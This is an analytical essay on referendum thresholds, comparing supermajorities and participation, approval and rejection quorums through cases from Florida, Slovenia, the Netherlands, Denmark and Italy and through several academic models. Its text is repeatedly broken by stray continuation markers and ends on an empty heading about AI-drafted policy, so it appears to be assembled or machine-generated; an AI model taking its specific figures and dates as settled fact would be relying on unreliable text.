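Florida adopted its 60% rule in November 2006, when amendments needed only a simple majority. It won 57.8% of the vote, less than the rule itself requires. In 2024 the rule blocked an abortion amendment that won 57.2%. Repealing the rule would now take 60%.

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule would defeat it in a vote held under the existing rule. In their model, people who expect to oppose most future changes prefer a high threshold. Simple majority failed this test in Florida in 2006, when a simple majority of voters chose to replace it. Voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah kept simple majority in 2026.

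California's legislature had planned a constitutional remedy, ACA 13. A citizens' amendment that sought a 60% threshold for other measures would itself have needed 60% (Ballotpedia, *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*). Critics called the proposal a poison pill, as Harvey reported for California Black Media. Lawmakers withdrew it in June 2026, before it reached voters, as part of the deal with taxpayer and business groups that put Proposition 43 on the ballot (Ballotpedia 2026). ACA 13 covered only citizens' proposals, so it would not have applied to Proposition 43 or to any of the other restrictions that legislatures proposed that November.

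The argument for such a rule is consistency. If 57% support is too little to change a constitution, it is hard to see why it should be enough to change the rules for all future amendments. A rule like ACA 13 would also require the same share of the vote to adopt a threshold as to abolish it. But it would let 41% of voters keep simple majority in force against the wishes of 59%, and supporters of simple majority object to this kind of minority veto elsewhere.

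In July 2005, voters in San Marino considered two proposals to raise the quorum for referendums from 32% of registered voters to 40%. About 73% of valid votes favoured each proposal, but both failed because only 6,880 people voted, fewer than the existing quorum of 10,143.

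## Thresholds on a vote to reject a law

San Marino's voters were deciding whether to adopt a change, so missing the quorum left the old rule in force. In a popular veto on a new law, missing the quorum lets the law take effect. A threshold therefore makes winning harder for the side that opposes the default outcome. With a 50% participation quorum, opponents of a new policy may be able to block it in a ratification vote without voting, but in a popular veto they may need votes from half the electorate.

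### The smallest vote that blocks a policy

Let y be the share of registered voters willing to vote for a new policy, and n the share who vote against it. We ignore blank ballots and assume that a tie leaves the default in place.

In a ratification vote, opponents can defeat the policy by staying at home if y is below the participation or approval quorum. If y meets the quorum, or under a simple majority, they need n to be at least y.

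In a popular veto, the opponents have to meet the conditions:

- Under a simple majority, n must exceed y.
- Under a participation quorum t, n must exceed y and n + y must be at least t. If the law's supporters stay at home, y drops out and opponents need t on their own.
- Under a rejection quorum r, n must exceed y and must also be at least r.

The table applies these conditions to the running example, in which 28% of registered voters support the policy. It gives the smallest share of registered voters that can block the policy by voting against it.

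| Threshold | Ratification vote, supporters vote | Popular veto, supporters vote | Popular veto, supporters stay home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 28% | Just over 28% | One vote |
| 60% supermajority | 18.7% | 42% | One vote |
| 50% participation quorum | None | Just over 28% | 50% |
| 20% approval quorum (ratification) or rejection quorum (veto) | 28% | Just over 28% | 20% |
| 30% approval quorum (ratification) or rejection quorum (veto) | None | 30% | 30% |

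A supermajority rule also favors the opposite side when the vote is on rejecting a law. If a proposal needs 60% to pass, its opponents can block it with two votes for every three in favor, but if rejecting a law takes 60%, its opponents need three votes for every two in favor.

Under the participation quorum, supporters of the law now face the no-show paradox. Opponents need just over 28% of the electorate if all supporters vote, but 50% if they all stay at home. Supporters therefore do better to boycott the vote unless they make up at least half the electorate. A perfect boycott turns a participation quorum of t into a rejection quorum of t. Without a boycott, opponents may need only a little more than t/2, if supporters cast the other half of the required votes. With a 50% participation quorum, the share of the electorate needed to reject a law can therefore range from just over 25% to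 50%, depending largely on how many of the law's supporters vote.

A rejection quorum counts only No votes, so supporters of the law can vote for it without helping to meet the quorum. Opponents can likewise vote No without helping to meet an approval quorum. Some supporters may still not vote if they expect the No vote to miss a rejection quorum.

### New laws and old ones

In a popular veto on a law already in force, as under Article 75 of Italy's constitution, a quorum protects existing policy. Slovakia requires more than half of eligible voters to take part in a referendum. In July 2026, 93.43% of those who took part wanted to scrap a lifetime annuity for certain office holders, including the prime minister, Robert Fico, but the annuity stayed because turnout was 16.13%, according to TASR's *State Electoral Commission Confirms Referendum Not Valid, Turnout Was 16.13 percent*. A second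 question, which proposed restoring the Special Prosecutor's Office and the National Crime Agency, failed for the same reason, so the quorum protected existing policy there too.

Fico stayed away from the polls. *Je to oficiálne! Referendum stroskotalo a je NEPLATNÉ*, a report in the tabloid Topky, reproduced his comments that he had done nothing to oppose the referendum and that turnout would have been even lower if his side had. The quorum gave his side little reason to campaign, but it probably did not decide the result by itself. Only about 15% of registered voters wanted to scrap the annuity, which would also have fallen short of Slovenia's 20% threshold. A political scientist quoted by Topky blamed the low turnout on lukewarm support from the other opposition parties and on the summer holidays.

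According to the Government of Slovenia, if 30 deputies request a referendum on a constitutional amendment, the amendment passes only if a majority votes for it and more than half of all voters take part. Opponents could therefore block an amendment by staying at home, but to block an ordinary law they have to vote against it. Nobody had yet used the constitutional procedure when Robert Podolnjak, a Croatian constitutional scholar, compared Slovenia's rules with Croatia's in 2015.

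Podolnjak (2015), in *Constitutional Reforms of Citizen-Initiated Referendum*, describes how Croatia removed its referendum thresholds. Most national referendums had required a turnout above 50%, and joining an association of states had required Yes votes from a majority of the electorate. Parliament removed both rules in 2010 to make it easier to approve EU membership. In December 2013, Croatians voted on a citizens' initiative to define marriage in the constitution as a union of a woman and a man. It won 65.87% of the vote on a turnout of 37.9%, so about a quarter of the electorate changed the constitution. Under the old turnout rule, the vote would have been invalid.

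That same month, Croatia's parliament considered approval quorums for citizens' initiatives: 50% of all voters for constitutional amendments, 35% for organic laws (a special category of important laws) and 25% for ordinary laws. The plan collapsed when a small party withdrew its support. The Croatian threshold on Yes votes would have protected the existing constitution from changes proposed by citizens. The rejection quorum that Slovenia had just adopted is a threshold on No votes, and it protects what parliament has just decided.

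### How Slovenia arrived at one fifth

Before 2013, a simple majority was enough to defeat a Slovenian law. Forty thousand voters, a third of the deputies or the upper house could force a vote. Opposition parties often used this power, and between December 2010 and March 2012 voters rejected six laws in a row, including a pension reform, despite the government's warning that rejecting it would lead to a debt crisis. The Slovenian Democratic Party (SDS) had asked for several of these referendums in opposition, but after it came to power it faced demands for referendums on its own economic laws. Podolnjak considers this reversal one reason the parties finally agreed to reform the referendum rules.

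The first plan was a participation quorum of 35%. The Slovenia Times' *Agreement on Changes to Referendum Rules* reported that all parties except New Slovenia had tentatively accepted it. The constitutional scholars advising parliament objected, citing Italy's experience, and proposed a rejection quorum of a quarter of the electorate instead. The Slovenia Times' *Parliament Backs Changes to Referendum Legislation* reported that a deputy, Tanko, proposed one fifth late in the process, and that every parliamentary group agreed despite a warning from one of the scholars. The National Assembly adopted the amendments in May 2013 by 86 votes to 1. The amendments also allowed only a group of 40,000 voters to demand a vote, and excluded taxes, the state budget and several other subjects from referendums.

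The new 20% rejection quorum can be harder or easier to meet than the 35% turnout rule. It is harder when the two sides are almost equal, because opponents reach 20% of the electorate only at a turnout of about 40%. If the law's supporters stay at home, opponents need 20% of the electorate instead of 35%.

The next table compares some actual votes with these rules. The figures up to 2015 come from Kambič (2016), in *Constitutional Democracy in Slovenia Between the Scylla and Charybdis*, with two misprints corrected. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because turnout includes spoiled ballots.

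| Vote | Turnout | Voted against | No votes as share of electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010, public broadcasting | 14.8% | 72.3% | 11% |
| April 2011, occasional work | 34.0% | 80.1% | 27% |
| June 2011, pensions | 40.5% | 72.1% | 29% |
| March 2012, marriage and family | 30.3% | 54.6% | 16% |
| June 2014, archives | 11.7% | 67.4% | 8% |
| December 2015, marriage and family | 36.4% | 63.5% | 23% |
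| November 2025, assisted dying | 40.9% | 53.4% | 22% |
| October 2026, parliamentary inquiries | 54.8% | 51.4% | 28% |

If the same people had voted under the present rule, the broadcasting law of 2010 and the family law of 2012 would have survived, but the occasional work law would still have been rejected. Under the 35% turnout plan, the vote on that law would have missed the quorum by about 17,000 voters, even though four out of five voters opposed it. If an invalid result had left laws in force, supporters could have saved every law in the table by all abstaining, because the No vote never reached 35% of the electorate.

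The late cut from 25% to 20% also mattered in at least two of Slovenia's rejections since 2013. The No votes of 2015 and November 2025 were enough to meet a 20% quorum but not a 25% one. A higher quorum might not have saved those laws, though, because opponents might have campaigned harder to reach it.

### Laws that survived and laws that fell

The first vote under the new rule, in June 2014, concerned restrictions on access to personal information in communist-era security files. About 135,000 people, two thirds of those who voted, opposed the law, but rejecting it required roughly 343,000 votes against, so it took effect.

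The Associated Press report *Slovenes hold referendum on communist-era files*, published in the Washington Examiner, wrongly attributed the result to turnout below a 20% threshold. The error made no difference in 2014 because turnout was below 12%. It would have mattered for the family law of 2012, when turnout was 30% but only 16% of the electorate voted against. Voters could have rejected that law under a 20% participation quorum but not under a 20% rejection quorum.

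The 2015 referendum was again about marriage and family, and this time the No vote was large enough to reject the law. The National Assembly had tried to prevent the referendum, arguing that the law removed an unconstitutionality. Such laws cannot be put to a referendum, but the Constitutional Court overruled the Assembly. A law's opponents therefore face obstacles besides the rejection quorum.

In November 2025, with 99.47% of ballots counted, opponents of the assisted dying law had 366,593 votes and needed 339,205 to meet the quorum, according to Krstarica's *Slovenački birači na referendumu odbacili Zakon o eutanaziji*, a Serbian report based on the Beta news agency. They were about 27,000 votes above the quorum and about 47,000 ahead of the law's supporters. About 47,000 more Yes votes would have saved the law even if the No vote had stayed the same.

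Earlier that year, in May, Slovenians also rejected a law on a pension supplement for artists. Turnout was below 30%, and more than nine out of ten voters were against the law. Most of its supporters evidently stayed home, which would have been a good strategy under the 35% turnout plan. Under the rejection quorum, opponents needed only the votes of one fifth of the electorate, which they received.

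### The vote of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, Slovenians voted on a law changing the rules for parliamentary inquiries, which the National Assembly had passed in May. Slovenske novice's *Razkrivamo podrobnosti o padcu zakona o parlamentarni preiskavi* (2026) explains that people under investigation would generally have lost the right to seek constitutional review at the start of an inquiry, and would have had to go to an administrative court after the inquiry commission had finished. Știrile ProTV's *Slovenii au respins la limită, prin referendum, un program de reforme* reported that the opposition accused the government of SDS leader Janez Janša of creating a political police. Before it returned to government, the SDS had campaigned successfully to defeat laws in both referendums of 2025.

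To reject the law, opponents needed a majority and at least 339,706 votes, one fifth of the electorate (Delo's *Kaj pomeni zavrnitveni kvorum?*). They won by 474,898 votes to 449,814, or 51.36%, according to the 21 October count reported in Primorske novice's *Tudi po današnji posodobitvi izidi referendumov nespremenjeni* (2026), so the law did not take effect. The majority was the harder condition to meet, because opponents exceeded the quorum by about 135,000 votes but won by only 25,084.

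The same votes would have produced different results under other rules. No votes made up 28.0% of the electorate, enough for the 25% quorum the experts recommended in 2013 but about 35,000 votes short of a 30% rejection quorum like Denmark's. Under a 50% participation quorum, opponents would also have won, since turnout was 54.8%. But if about 81,000 of the law's supporters, fewer than one in five, had stayed at home, turnout would have fallen below 50% and the law would have survived.

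Turnout was unusually high. According to *Ena najvišjih volilnih udeležb*, only three earlier questions had drawn more voters: EU membership, NATO membership and a law on insurance companies, whose referendum fell on the same day as a presidential election. Three advisory questions on the same 2026 ballot as the inquiry law may have brought out people who cared little about inquiries. These questions had no rejection quorum, and one of them, on abolishing the public broadcasting levy, lost by only 2,859 votes.

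A majority backed the inquiry law in five of the eight electoral units, so opponents would have lost if they had also needed to win most units.

Since 2013, Slovenia has held eleven legislative referendums, and opponents reached the rejection quorum in five. Trade unions requested another, due on 6 December 2026, on a law containing economic intervention measures. The quorum is 339,751 votes. According to Delo's *Koliko glasov je potrebnih, da interventni zakon pade*, the register at the end of October included 115,445 people who live permanently abroad. They raise the quorum by about 23,000 votes, whether or not they vote.

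### Switzerland, Denmark and Ireland

Like an approval quorum, a rejection quorum r makes no difference once turnout reaches 2r, which gives a simple way to compare countries.

| Country | Who can bring about the vote | What it takes to reject a law | Turnout at which a bare majority is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 50,000 voters | A majority | Any |
| Slovenia | 40,000 voters | A majority, and 20% of the electorate against | 40% |
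| Denmark | One third of parliament | A majority, and 30% of the electorate against | 60% |
| Ireland | A majority of the Senate and one third of the lower house, with the president's agreement | A majority, and one third of the electorate against | 66.7% |
| Netherlands, 2015–2018 | 300,000 voters | A majority and a 30% turnout (advisory) | 30% |

Switzerland's optional referendum has no quorum, so supporters of a law cannot save it by staying at home. In November 2024, Swiss voters rejected a plan to widen several motorways, with 52.7% against on a turnout of about 45%. About 24% of the electorate voted no, enough to meet Slovenia's rule but not Denmark's. At that turnout, Denmark's 30% quorum would require two thirds of the votes cast to be against. If Switzerland adopted the Danish rule, campaigns would have to change, because defenders of a law could often win with little more than a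 third of the vote.

Danish turnout is much higher, so the 30% rule is easier to meet there. Opposition parties forced votes on four land laws in 1963, and voters rejected all four on a turnout of about 73%. The same 30% rule applies when parliament agrees to transfer powers to an international body but does not reach a five-sixths majority. In June 1992, 50.7% of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty on European Union. Turnout was about 83%, so the No voters made up 42% of the electorate. The minimum applied to the side that wanted to stop the treaty, although the vote is usually described as one on ratification. Denmark's 40% approval quorum for constitutional amendments instead applies to the side that wants the change.

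Ireland has never held a referendum of the kind in the table. Its many referendums have concerned the constitution, for which a simple majority is enough. When voters rejected the two amendments of March 2024, turnout was about 44%, and the No votes were roughly 30% and 32% of the electorate. With the same votes on two ordinary bills, both bills would have become law.

### The Netherlands and the Ukraine agreement

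The Dutch advisory referendum law took effect in July 2015. If at least 30% of the electorate voted and a majority opposed a law, the government had to reconsider it and either propose its repeal or ask parliament to confirm it.

The first vote, on 6 April 2016, concerned the EU's association agreement with Ukraine, which parliament had approved. Some supporters of the agreement voted for it, while others stayed at home, hoping turnout would fall short of the quorum.

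| | Votes | Share of electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Against the agreement | 2,509,395 | 19.5% |
| For the agreement | 1,571,874 | 12.2% |
| Blank and invalid | 70,344 | 0.5% |
| Turnout | 4,151,613 | 32.3% |

The quorum was 3,858,798 voters. If another 293,000 supporters of the agreement, fewer than one in five of those who voted, had stayed at home, the result would have been invalid. It is impossible to tell from the count how many other supporters did stay at home. Without any Yes votes, turnout would have been about 20%, below the quorum, so the No majority counted only because enough supporters voted.

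They could not easily have avoided this. A supporter needed to vote if turnout was going to pass 30% anyway, but to stay at home if it was going to fall just short. An opponent needed to vote in either case. As the table of smallest blocking votes implies, the 30% quorum required No votes from between just over 15% and 30% of the electorate, depending on how many supporters voted. The actual No vote, 19.5% of the electorate, was enough.

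The vote was advisory, so it did not block the agreement. In December 2016, EU leaders adopted a decision stating, among other things, that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for membership. The Dutch parliament approved ratification in 2017.

The second and last vote under the referendum law took place in March 2018, on new powers for the intelligence services. It was held on the same day as municipal elections, and turnout was about 51.5%, so a boycott had little chance of success. Of those who voted, 49.4% opposed the intelligence law, 46.5% supported it, and the rest cast blank ballots. The government kept the intelligence law with some changes, and parliament abolished the advisory referendum later that year.

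Dutch debate afterwards turned to an "uitkomstdrempel" (outcome threshold), which is a rejection quorum. In December 2018, a state commission on the parliamentary system, chaired by Johan Remkes, recommended a binding referendum with such a threshold. This would remove the dilemma supporters faced in 2016, but results would depend heavily on the level chosen. At Slovenia's 20%, the opponents of the Ukraine agreement would have been about 63,000 votes short, while the No vote of 2018, about a quarter of the electorate, would have been enough. At Denmark's 30%, neither vote would have been enough.

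The 2016 count is only a rough guide to how a vote with an outcome threshold would have gone. Supporters would have had no tactical reason to abstain, and opponents would have needed to find those additional 63,000 votes on their own side, since Yes votes would no longer have counted toward the threshold.

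## Arguments for and against requiring more than a majority

If the Dutch parliament adopts an outcome threshold, the choice between Slovenia's 20% and Denmark's 30% depends on what the threshold is meant to achieve. Bhatt and colleagues write that lawmakers usually want a quorum to make results legitimate, to make them representative or to protect a minority, and they add a statistical reason. A proposal in another recent paper would use turnout to determine whether citizens or parliament should make the final decision.

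A threshold adds a condition to winning a majority, so in a ratification vote it can only stop proposals that would otherwise pass. It cannot help when a change that most people want loses because its supporters stay at home.

### Legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy has three premises:

- A referendum result binds everyone, including people who did not vote.
- It has authority over them only if a substantial part of the electorate took part in it or supported it.
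- When turnout is low, even a large majority of the votes comes from a small part of the electorate.

Supporters of turnout quorums argue that a result on a low turnout should leave the default in place. In the Marshall Islands vote of April 2025, for example, turnout was around 10%, so each of the six constitutional amendments that passed had the support of at most about a tenth of registered voters.

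Parliamentary elections are a counterexample to the second premise, since they are normally valid at any turnout. A coalition that wins 45% of the vote on a 60% turnout has the support of 27% of registered voters, and it may pass laws for years. It is hard to see why that much support should be enough to make a law but not to repeal one.

Defenders of quorums can reply that an election has to produce a government, whereas a referendum can leave the status quo in place. That is true, but it doesn't give the status quo any authority. In June 2025 about 12 million Italians voted for repeal, and the laws they voted against survived because turnout fell short of the quorum. A better reply is that members of parliament debate a law, amend it and answer for it at the next election, while voters in a referendum do none of this. But a minimum turnout doesn't make voters deliberate either, so this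 supports better preparation of referendums more than it supports a quorum.

A participation quorum may also cause the low turnout that it penalises. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães found higher abstention in European referendums with participation quorums, and the Heidelberg laboratory experiments produced the same effect. A 40% turnout under such a quorum is therefore poor evidence that only 40% of people cared about the question. An approval quorum avoids much of this problem, but it can deny victory to a clear majority, as it did in Taiwan in 2025, and that majority may not regard the result as legitimate.

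Pauly names Switzerland and Estonia as countries with no quorum, where a referendum is valid however few people vote. Swiss practice suggests that citizens can accept decisions made on a turnout of about 45%. But the Swiss have long experience of voting several times a year, and people in a country that rarely holds referendums may react differently.

### An organised minority and a silent electorate

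Fear of an organised minority led Italy's Constituent Assembly to adopt a quorum. This fear rests on the assumption that people who want a change have a reason to turn out, while people who are content with the law may not notice that it is under threat. On this view, low turnout hides opposition to the change, so absent voters should count, at least in part, as supporters of the existing policy.

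This argument has some arithmetical support. Let Y and N be the Yes and No votes as shares of the electorate, and A the share that did not vote. A majority of the electorate opposes the proposal if more than 1/2 + (Y − N)/(2A) of the non-voters oppose it, assuming all of them have a view.

| Turnout | Yes share of the votes | Share of absent voters who would have to oppose the proposal |
|---|---|---|
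| 10% | 70% | 52% |
| 30% | 70% | 59% |
| 45% | 62% | 60% |
| 80% | 55% | 70% |

At a turnout of 10%, a slight lean towards No among non-voters would outweigh a 70% Yes vote. But non-voters could just as easily lean towards Yes. Low turnout leaves the electorate's opinion uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that non-voters prefer the status quo. They may be indifferent, or they may trust the people who vote to know more about the subject. The Council of Europe's first referendum code, from 2007, rejected participation quorums because such a rule "assimilates voters who abstain to those who vote no".

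Italy's votes of 2022 and 2026 on the careers of judges and prosecutors can't settle the question. Many opponents evidently abstained in 2022, but the quorum gave them a reason to, so the comparison does not show how many would have stayed at home without one.

A more cautious version of the argument assumes only that a mistaken change is worse than a mistaken refusal to change, and it makes no assumption about what absent voters think. Suppose that adopting a proposal the electorate opposes does c times as much harm as rejecting one it favours. Adoption is then worthwhile only if the probability that the electorate favours the proposal is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, about 67% if c is 2 and 90% if c is 9. The value of c is plausibly high for secession, which is very hard to reverse. It is probably much closer to 1 for most ordinary laws,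 since parliament or the voters can reverse them.

If wrongly changing policy is riskier than wrongly keeping it, the burden should fall on the side that wants change. Slovenia's rejection quorum instead puts the burden on people who want to keep the law as it was before parliament changed it. The rule therefore needs a separate justification, for example that a law passed by an elected parliament deserves some deference even when a small majority of voters dislikes it.

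A participation quorum can protect a majority from a small minority, but in the Council of Europe's example it lets opponents who make up 5% of the electorate defeat a proposal that 48% support.

### Setting a quorum to match the electorate's view

Lawmakers concerned about absent voters could try to set a quorum so that a proposal passes exactly when most of the electorate favours it. *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome* (Zwart, 2010) shows that such a quorum can exist in theory.

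In a simple example, which is not Zwart's own model, 60% of a proposal's supporters vote but only 20% of its opponents do. Under a simple majority, the proposal passes if more than a quarter of the electorate favours it. Turnout rises with support, because supporters vote more often, and it is exactly 40% when the electorate is evenly divided. A participation quorum of 40% therefore always produces the result that most of the electorate prefers.

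| Participation quorum | Support the proposal needs in the electorate | Wrong results, if every level of support is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 30% | 25% | 25% |
| 35% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 50% | None |
| 45% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Above 60% | It cannot pass | 50% |

To choose 40%, lawmakers would have to know what share of each side will vote before anyone has proposed the question, and the quorum itself must not change those shares. If only half of the supporters vote, the 40% quorum blocks every proposal with less than two thirds of the electorate behind it. It does the same if all opponents boycott the vote. Zwart concludes that these assumptions make the quorum unrealistic to implement. An earlier version, *Fixing the quorum* (Zwart 2007), reported that the right quorum exists, but its summary did not include this warning.

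Zwart also finds that a second equilibrium can exist in which the proposal always fails. In the example, this would happen if supporters didn't vote because they expected turnout to fall short of the quorum.

When lawmakers don't know the best quorum, Zwart finds that setting it too high generally does more harm than setting it too low. The table has the same pattern. A quorum that is far too low gives the same result as a simple majority, which is wrong a quarter of the time. One that is far too high blocks everything, including proposals that almost everyone supports. A country that is unsure about its quorum therefore has a good reason to lower it.

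Setting an approval quorum requires less information than setting a turnout quorum. If 60% of supporters vote, an approval quorum of 30% of the electorate also gives the right result in every case, even if opponents boycott the vote, because their votes do not count towards it. Lawmakers would still have to predict what share of supporters will vote. Neither kind of quorum helps when opponents are more likely to vote than supporters. If 60% of opponents and 20% of supporters vote, a proposal needs the support of more than 75% of the electorate to pass under a simple majority, and adding a quorum can only raise that threshold.

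### Inferring the votes that have not arrived

In the model of Bhatt and colleagues, a planner who wants to follow the majority has to predict the votes that have not yet arrived. The planner assumes that each person has a fixed view and starts by treating every level of support as equally likely. Votes arrive over several days, and each day the planner either implements the side that is ahead or waits. The planner is rewarded for implementing the side that most of the electorate prefers and penalized for each day of waiting.

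Suppose four of seven voters have voted, three Yes and one No. Yes is the minority among all seven only if the other three are all opposed, which has a probability of 1 in 14, starting from equal odds. If a correct decision is worth 10, deciding now is worth 10 × 13/14, or 9.29 on average. In one of the paper's examples, each day of waiting reduces the payoff by 0.5, and the planner expects one vote on each of the first two days and five on the third. If the count is 3 to 1 after the first day, waiting is worth 9.20, so the planner should decide. With the same count after the second day, waiting is worth 9.41 because many votes are about to arrive, so the planner should wait.

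Bhatt and colleagues prove that the best rule always sets a required lead, which at first grows as votes come in. Later it shrinks, because too few voters remain to overturn it, and it is zero once everyone has voted. Higher stakes raise it, and fewer expected votes lower it. The exact rule has no simple formula, but a close approximation is to decide when

(L/V)² / (1/V − 1/F) ≥ 2 ln ρ − 2 ln ln ρ,

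where L is the lead, V the number of votes cast, F the forecast of the final number of votes and ρ the reward divided by the daily cost of waiting. The left side compares the lead with the uncertainty that further votes could still remove. Since few organisations could put a number on ρ, a planner can instead choose an error tolerance, the highest acceptable probability of going against the majority.

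They tested the rule on Polkadot, whose members vote for 28 days on software changes and on spending from a common treasury. They set the parameters using the first half of a sample running from June 2023 to October 2025, then replayed 466 referendums from the second half. With a 2% tolerance, the median decision came on day 11, after about 60% of the eventual votes had arrived and 15 days sooner than under Polkadot's own rule. The decision differed from the final outcome in eight referendums (1.7%). With a 10% tolerance, the rule saved 22 days but differed from the final outcome in 11.6% of referendums.

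The next table works out what the rule with a 2% tolerance would require if votes arrived at the average pace.

| Day | Votes cast | Smallest winning result that ends the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | None, even if the vote is unanimous |
| 5 | 70 | 63 to 7 |
| 11 | 116 | 83 to 33 |
| 20 | 148 | 89 to 59 |
| 28 | 159 | Any majority |

Two of the three researchers, Jonas Gehrlein and Kremena Valkanova, work for Parity Technologies, a company that develops Polkadot. The blockchain records every vote, so outsiders can check the result. The test's design matters more for the debate about quorums, because it leaves out people who never vote, the group that defenders of quorums worry about. An "error" in the test is a difference from the final count of those who voted, and the electorate is set at 496 accounts, the largest turnout in the first half of the data. The test also counts each account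 once, whereas Polkadot weights votes by the tokens behind them, and the two methods pick different winners in about 17% of referendums.

Early voters on Polkadot did not quite resemble later ones, so the researchers had to calibrate the required lead against past votes. The rule also takes the order in which votes arrive as given, but voters might respond to it by changing when they vote. Bhatt and colleagues mention that a minority could hold back its votes until the required lead has shrunk and then cast them all at once. One remedy they suggest is to invite randomly chosen groups to vote one after another, so that the order is unrelated to people's views.

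On the last day, the required lead falls to zero, and the rule follows whichever side is ahead at any turnout. A national referendum is in the same position, because officials count the votes only after the polls close. So the paper gives a reason to require high turnout before stopping a vote early, but not for a final result. This assumes that wrongly adopting a change is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. If wrongly adopting a change is worse, some lead is necessary even at the end, but it is very small in a large electorate. By the paper's method of inference, if 1,000 representative voters out of a million took part and 52% were in favour, it would be about 90% likely that a majority of the electorate was in favour. With 55% in favour, the chance of a mistake would be below one in a thousand.

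The statistical argument therefore cannot support a quorum near 50% in a national vote. A turnout of 0.1% is plenty if absent voters are like the people who vote, but the calculation no longer applies if they differ, because how well the result represents the electorate then depends on who votes as well as how many.

### Letting turnout decide who decides

When a referendum misses its quorum, the default usually stays in place. *Cloud Voting* (Gersbach and Kolleck, 2026) proposes giving the decision to parliament instead. Officials would invite a randomly drawn panel of citizens to vote on a question with two possible answers, and parliament would make its own recommendation on the same question. A constitutional rule would then determine which recommendation takes effect based on how many panel members voted.

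In the model, citizens are more likely to make the effort to learn about an issue when it affects them strongly, and informed citizens are more likely to vote. High turnout is therefore a sign that the issue is important and that the citizens' answer is reliable. Parliament knows how important the issue is and has useful information about the right policy, but it may have a political bias.

The size of that bias determines how the choice of institution should depend on turnout. The table illustrates this with invented figures for how often each institution chooses the right policy.

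| Turnout | Citizens | Parliament, little bias | Parliament, moderate bias | Parliament, strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 55% | 50% |
| Low | 70% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Middling | 75% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If parliament has little bias, it is equally reliable at every turnout, so the best rule is a single threshold above which citizens decide. If its bias is strong enough that it ignores its information, citizens do at least as well as parliament at every turnout. With a moderate bias, parliament follows its bias on small issues and its information on large ones, so both parliament and citizens become more reliable with turnout. As turnout rises in the table, the better choice switches from parliament to citizens, back to parliament and then to citizens again. Gersbach and Kolleck construct an example in which the best rule switches more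 than once, and others in which a single threshold is best despite moderate bias.

The best rule of this kind never does worse than always letting citizens decide or always letting parliament decide, because both are themselves rules of this kind. It does better than always relying on one institution if the other is sometimes more reliable. This comparison assumes that people's information and turnout stay the same, and it ignores the cost of running the system. Gersbach and Kolleck do not claim that adopting the rule would improve decisions once people respond to it.

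They also assume that citizens all want the same policy outcome and disagree only because they have different information. If interests conflict, some voters can gain by manipulating turnout. For example, suppose a panel of 1,000 decides by majority if at least 400 vote, and parliament decides otherwise. Parliament recommends adopting a proposal that 300 panel members would vote against and 200 would vote for. If all 500 vote, the panel rejects the proposal. If 101 supporters stay at home, turnout is 399, so parliament decides and the proposal passes. Supporters in Pauly's Dutch example are in the same position, because the city council decides if too few people take part.

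Cloud Voting is thus most promising for technical questions where people broadly share a goal and the main doubt is whether enough of them have studied the subject. It would also need a reasonable estimate of parliament's bias before anyone knew the questions.

### European recommendations

In the Council of Europe's 2022 code, the Venice Commission advises against turnout and approval quorums, but accepts an approval quorum or a special majority for fundamental constitutional questions, which it expects to arise only in exceptional circumstances. It also accepts territorial majorities in federal and regional states, especially for constitutional amendments. The code's guidelines do not mention rejection quorums, which set a minimum number of votes against a law, so they leave open whether Slovenia's is acceptable.

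The Commission has applied this advice to particular countries. The *Joint Opinion on the Draft Law on Referendum* found that Armenia's approval quorum of 25% was not in line with the code, although the quorum was in the country's constitution. The *Urgent Joint Opinion on the Draft Law 3612*, on Ukraine, repeated the advice and the exception for constitutional matters.

Italy requires a quorum for repealing ordinary laws but not for amending the constitution, which is the opposite of what the code's exception allows. The code's distinction fits the argument about harmful mistakes better, since constitutional changes are usually harder to undo. Il Post explains the Italian system by noting that constitutional amendments have already been through a slow parliamentary procedure. That is a reason to worry less about mistakes in those votes, but it does not explain why repealing an ordinary law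 needs a rule that gives opponents a reason to stay at home.

In *Updating guidelines to ensure fair referendums in Council of Europe member States* (2019), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national parliamentarians, the British MP Cheryl Gillan agrees with the purpose of thresholds, preventing major changes that go against the considered will of the population. But she concludes that "special thresholds are not the best means" of doing this. She recommends careful scrutiny of proposals before a vote, citizens' assemblies, balanced information and a signature requirement high enough to prove wide support. For citizens' initiatives, she suggests that a petition could lead first to a citizens' assembly, which might improve the proposal or advise against a referendum.

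The report also suggests advising against supermajorities, arguing that their effects are similar to those of approval quorums. That comparison is doubtful, because a supermajority gives opponents a reason to vote and a high approval quorum may not. The Venice Commission did not add such advice in 2022. Its code instead mentions a qualified majority as a possible alternative to an approval quorum on fundamental constitutional questions.

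In the resolution that followed, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe maintained that results should not depend on a minimum turnout. To avoid low participation, it said that states should as far as possible hold referendums only on subjects likely to attract significant public interest. It also opposed holding referendums at the same time as elections, one of the easiest ways to raise turnout, because it wanted voters to make well-informed decisions. The 2022 code discourages this only when the referendum concerns the institution up for election.

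The code's explanatory memorandum acknowledges that nobody can reliably know in advance which subjects will interest the public. It recommends using the number of signatures as a test, with a requirement high enough to filter out minor questions but not so high that referendums become impossible in practice. Opponents cannot defeat a signature requirement by staying away, as they can a turnout quorum. But signatures are a weak guide to turnout. Italy requires 500,000, only about 1% of its electorate, and most Italian repeal votes since 1997 have had a turnout of about a third or less.

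The code also advises giving voters a say, automatically or on request, when constitutional rules on referendums change. The American legislatures that proposed higher thresholds in 2026 had to ask the voters, and most of them refused. Slovenia's parliament introduced its rejection quorum in 2013 without a referendum.

In *Promoting the revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2024), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed the code and invited national parliaments to update their rules to match. The invitation is not binding, and a governing majority that benefits from a quorum has little reason to accept it.

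## Thresholds for citizens' votes on policy drafted by AI

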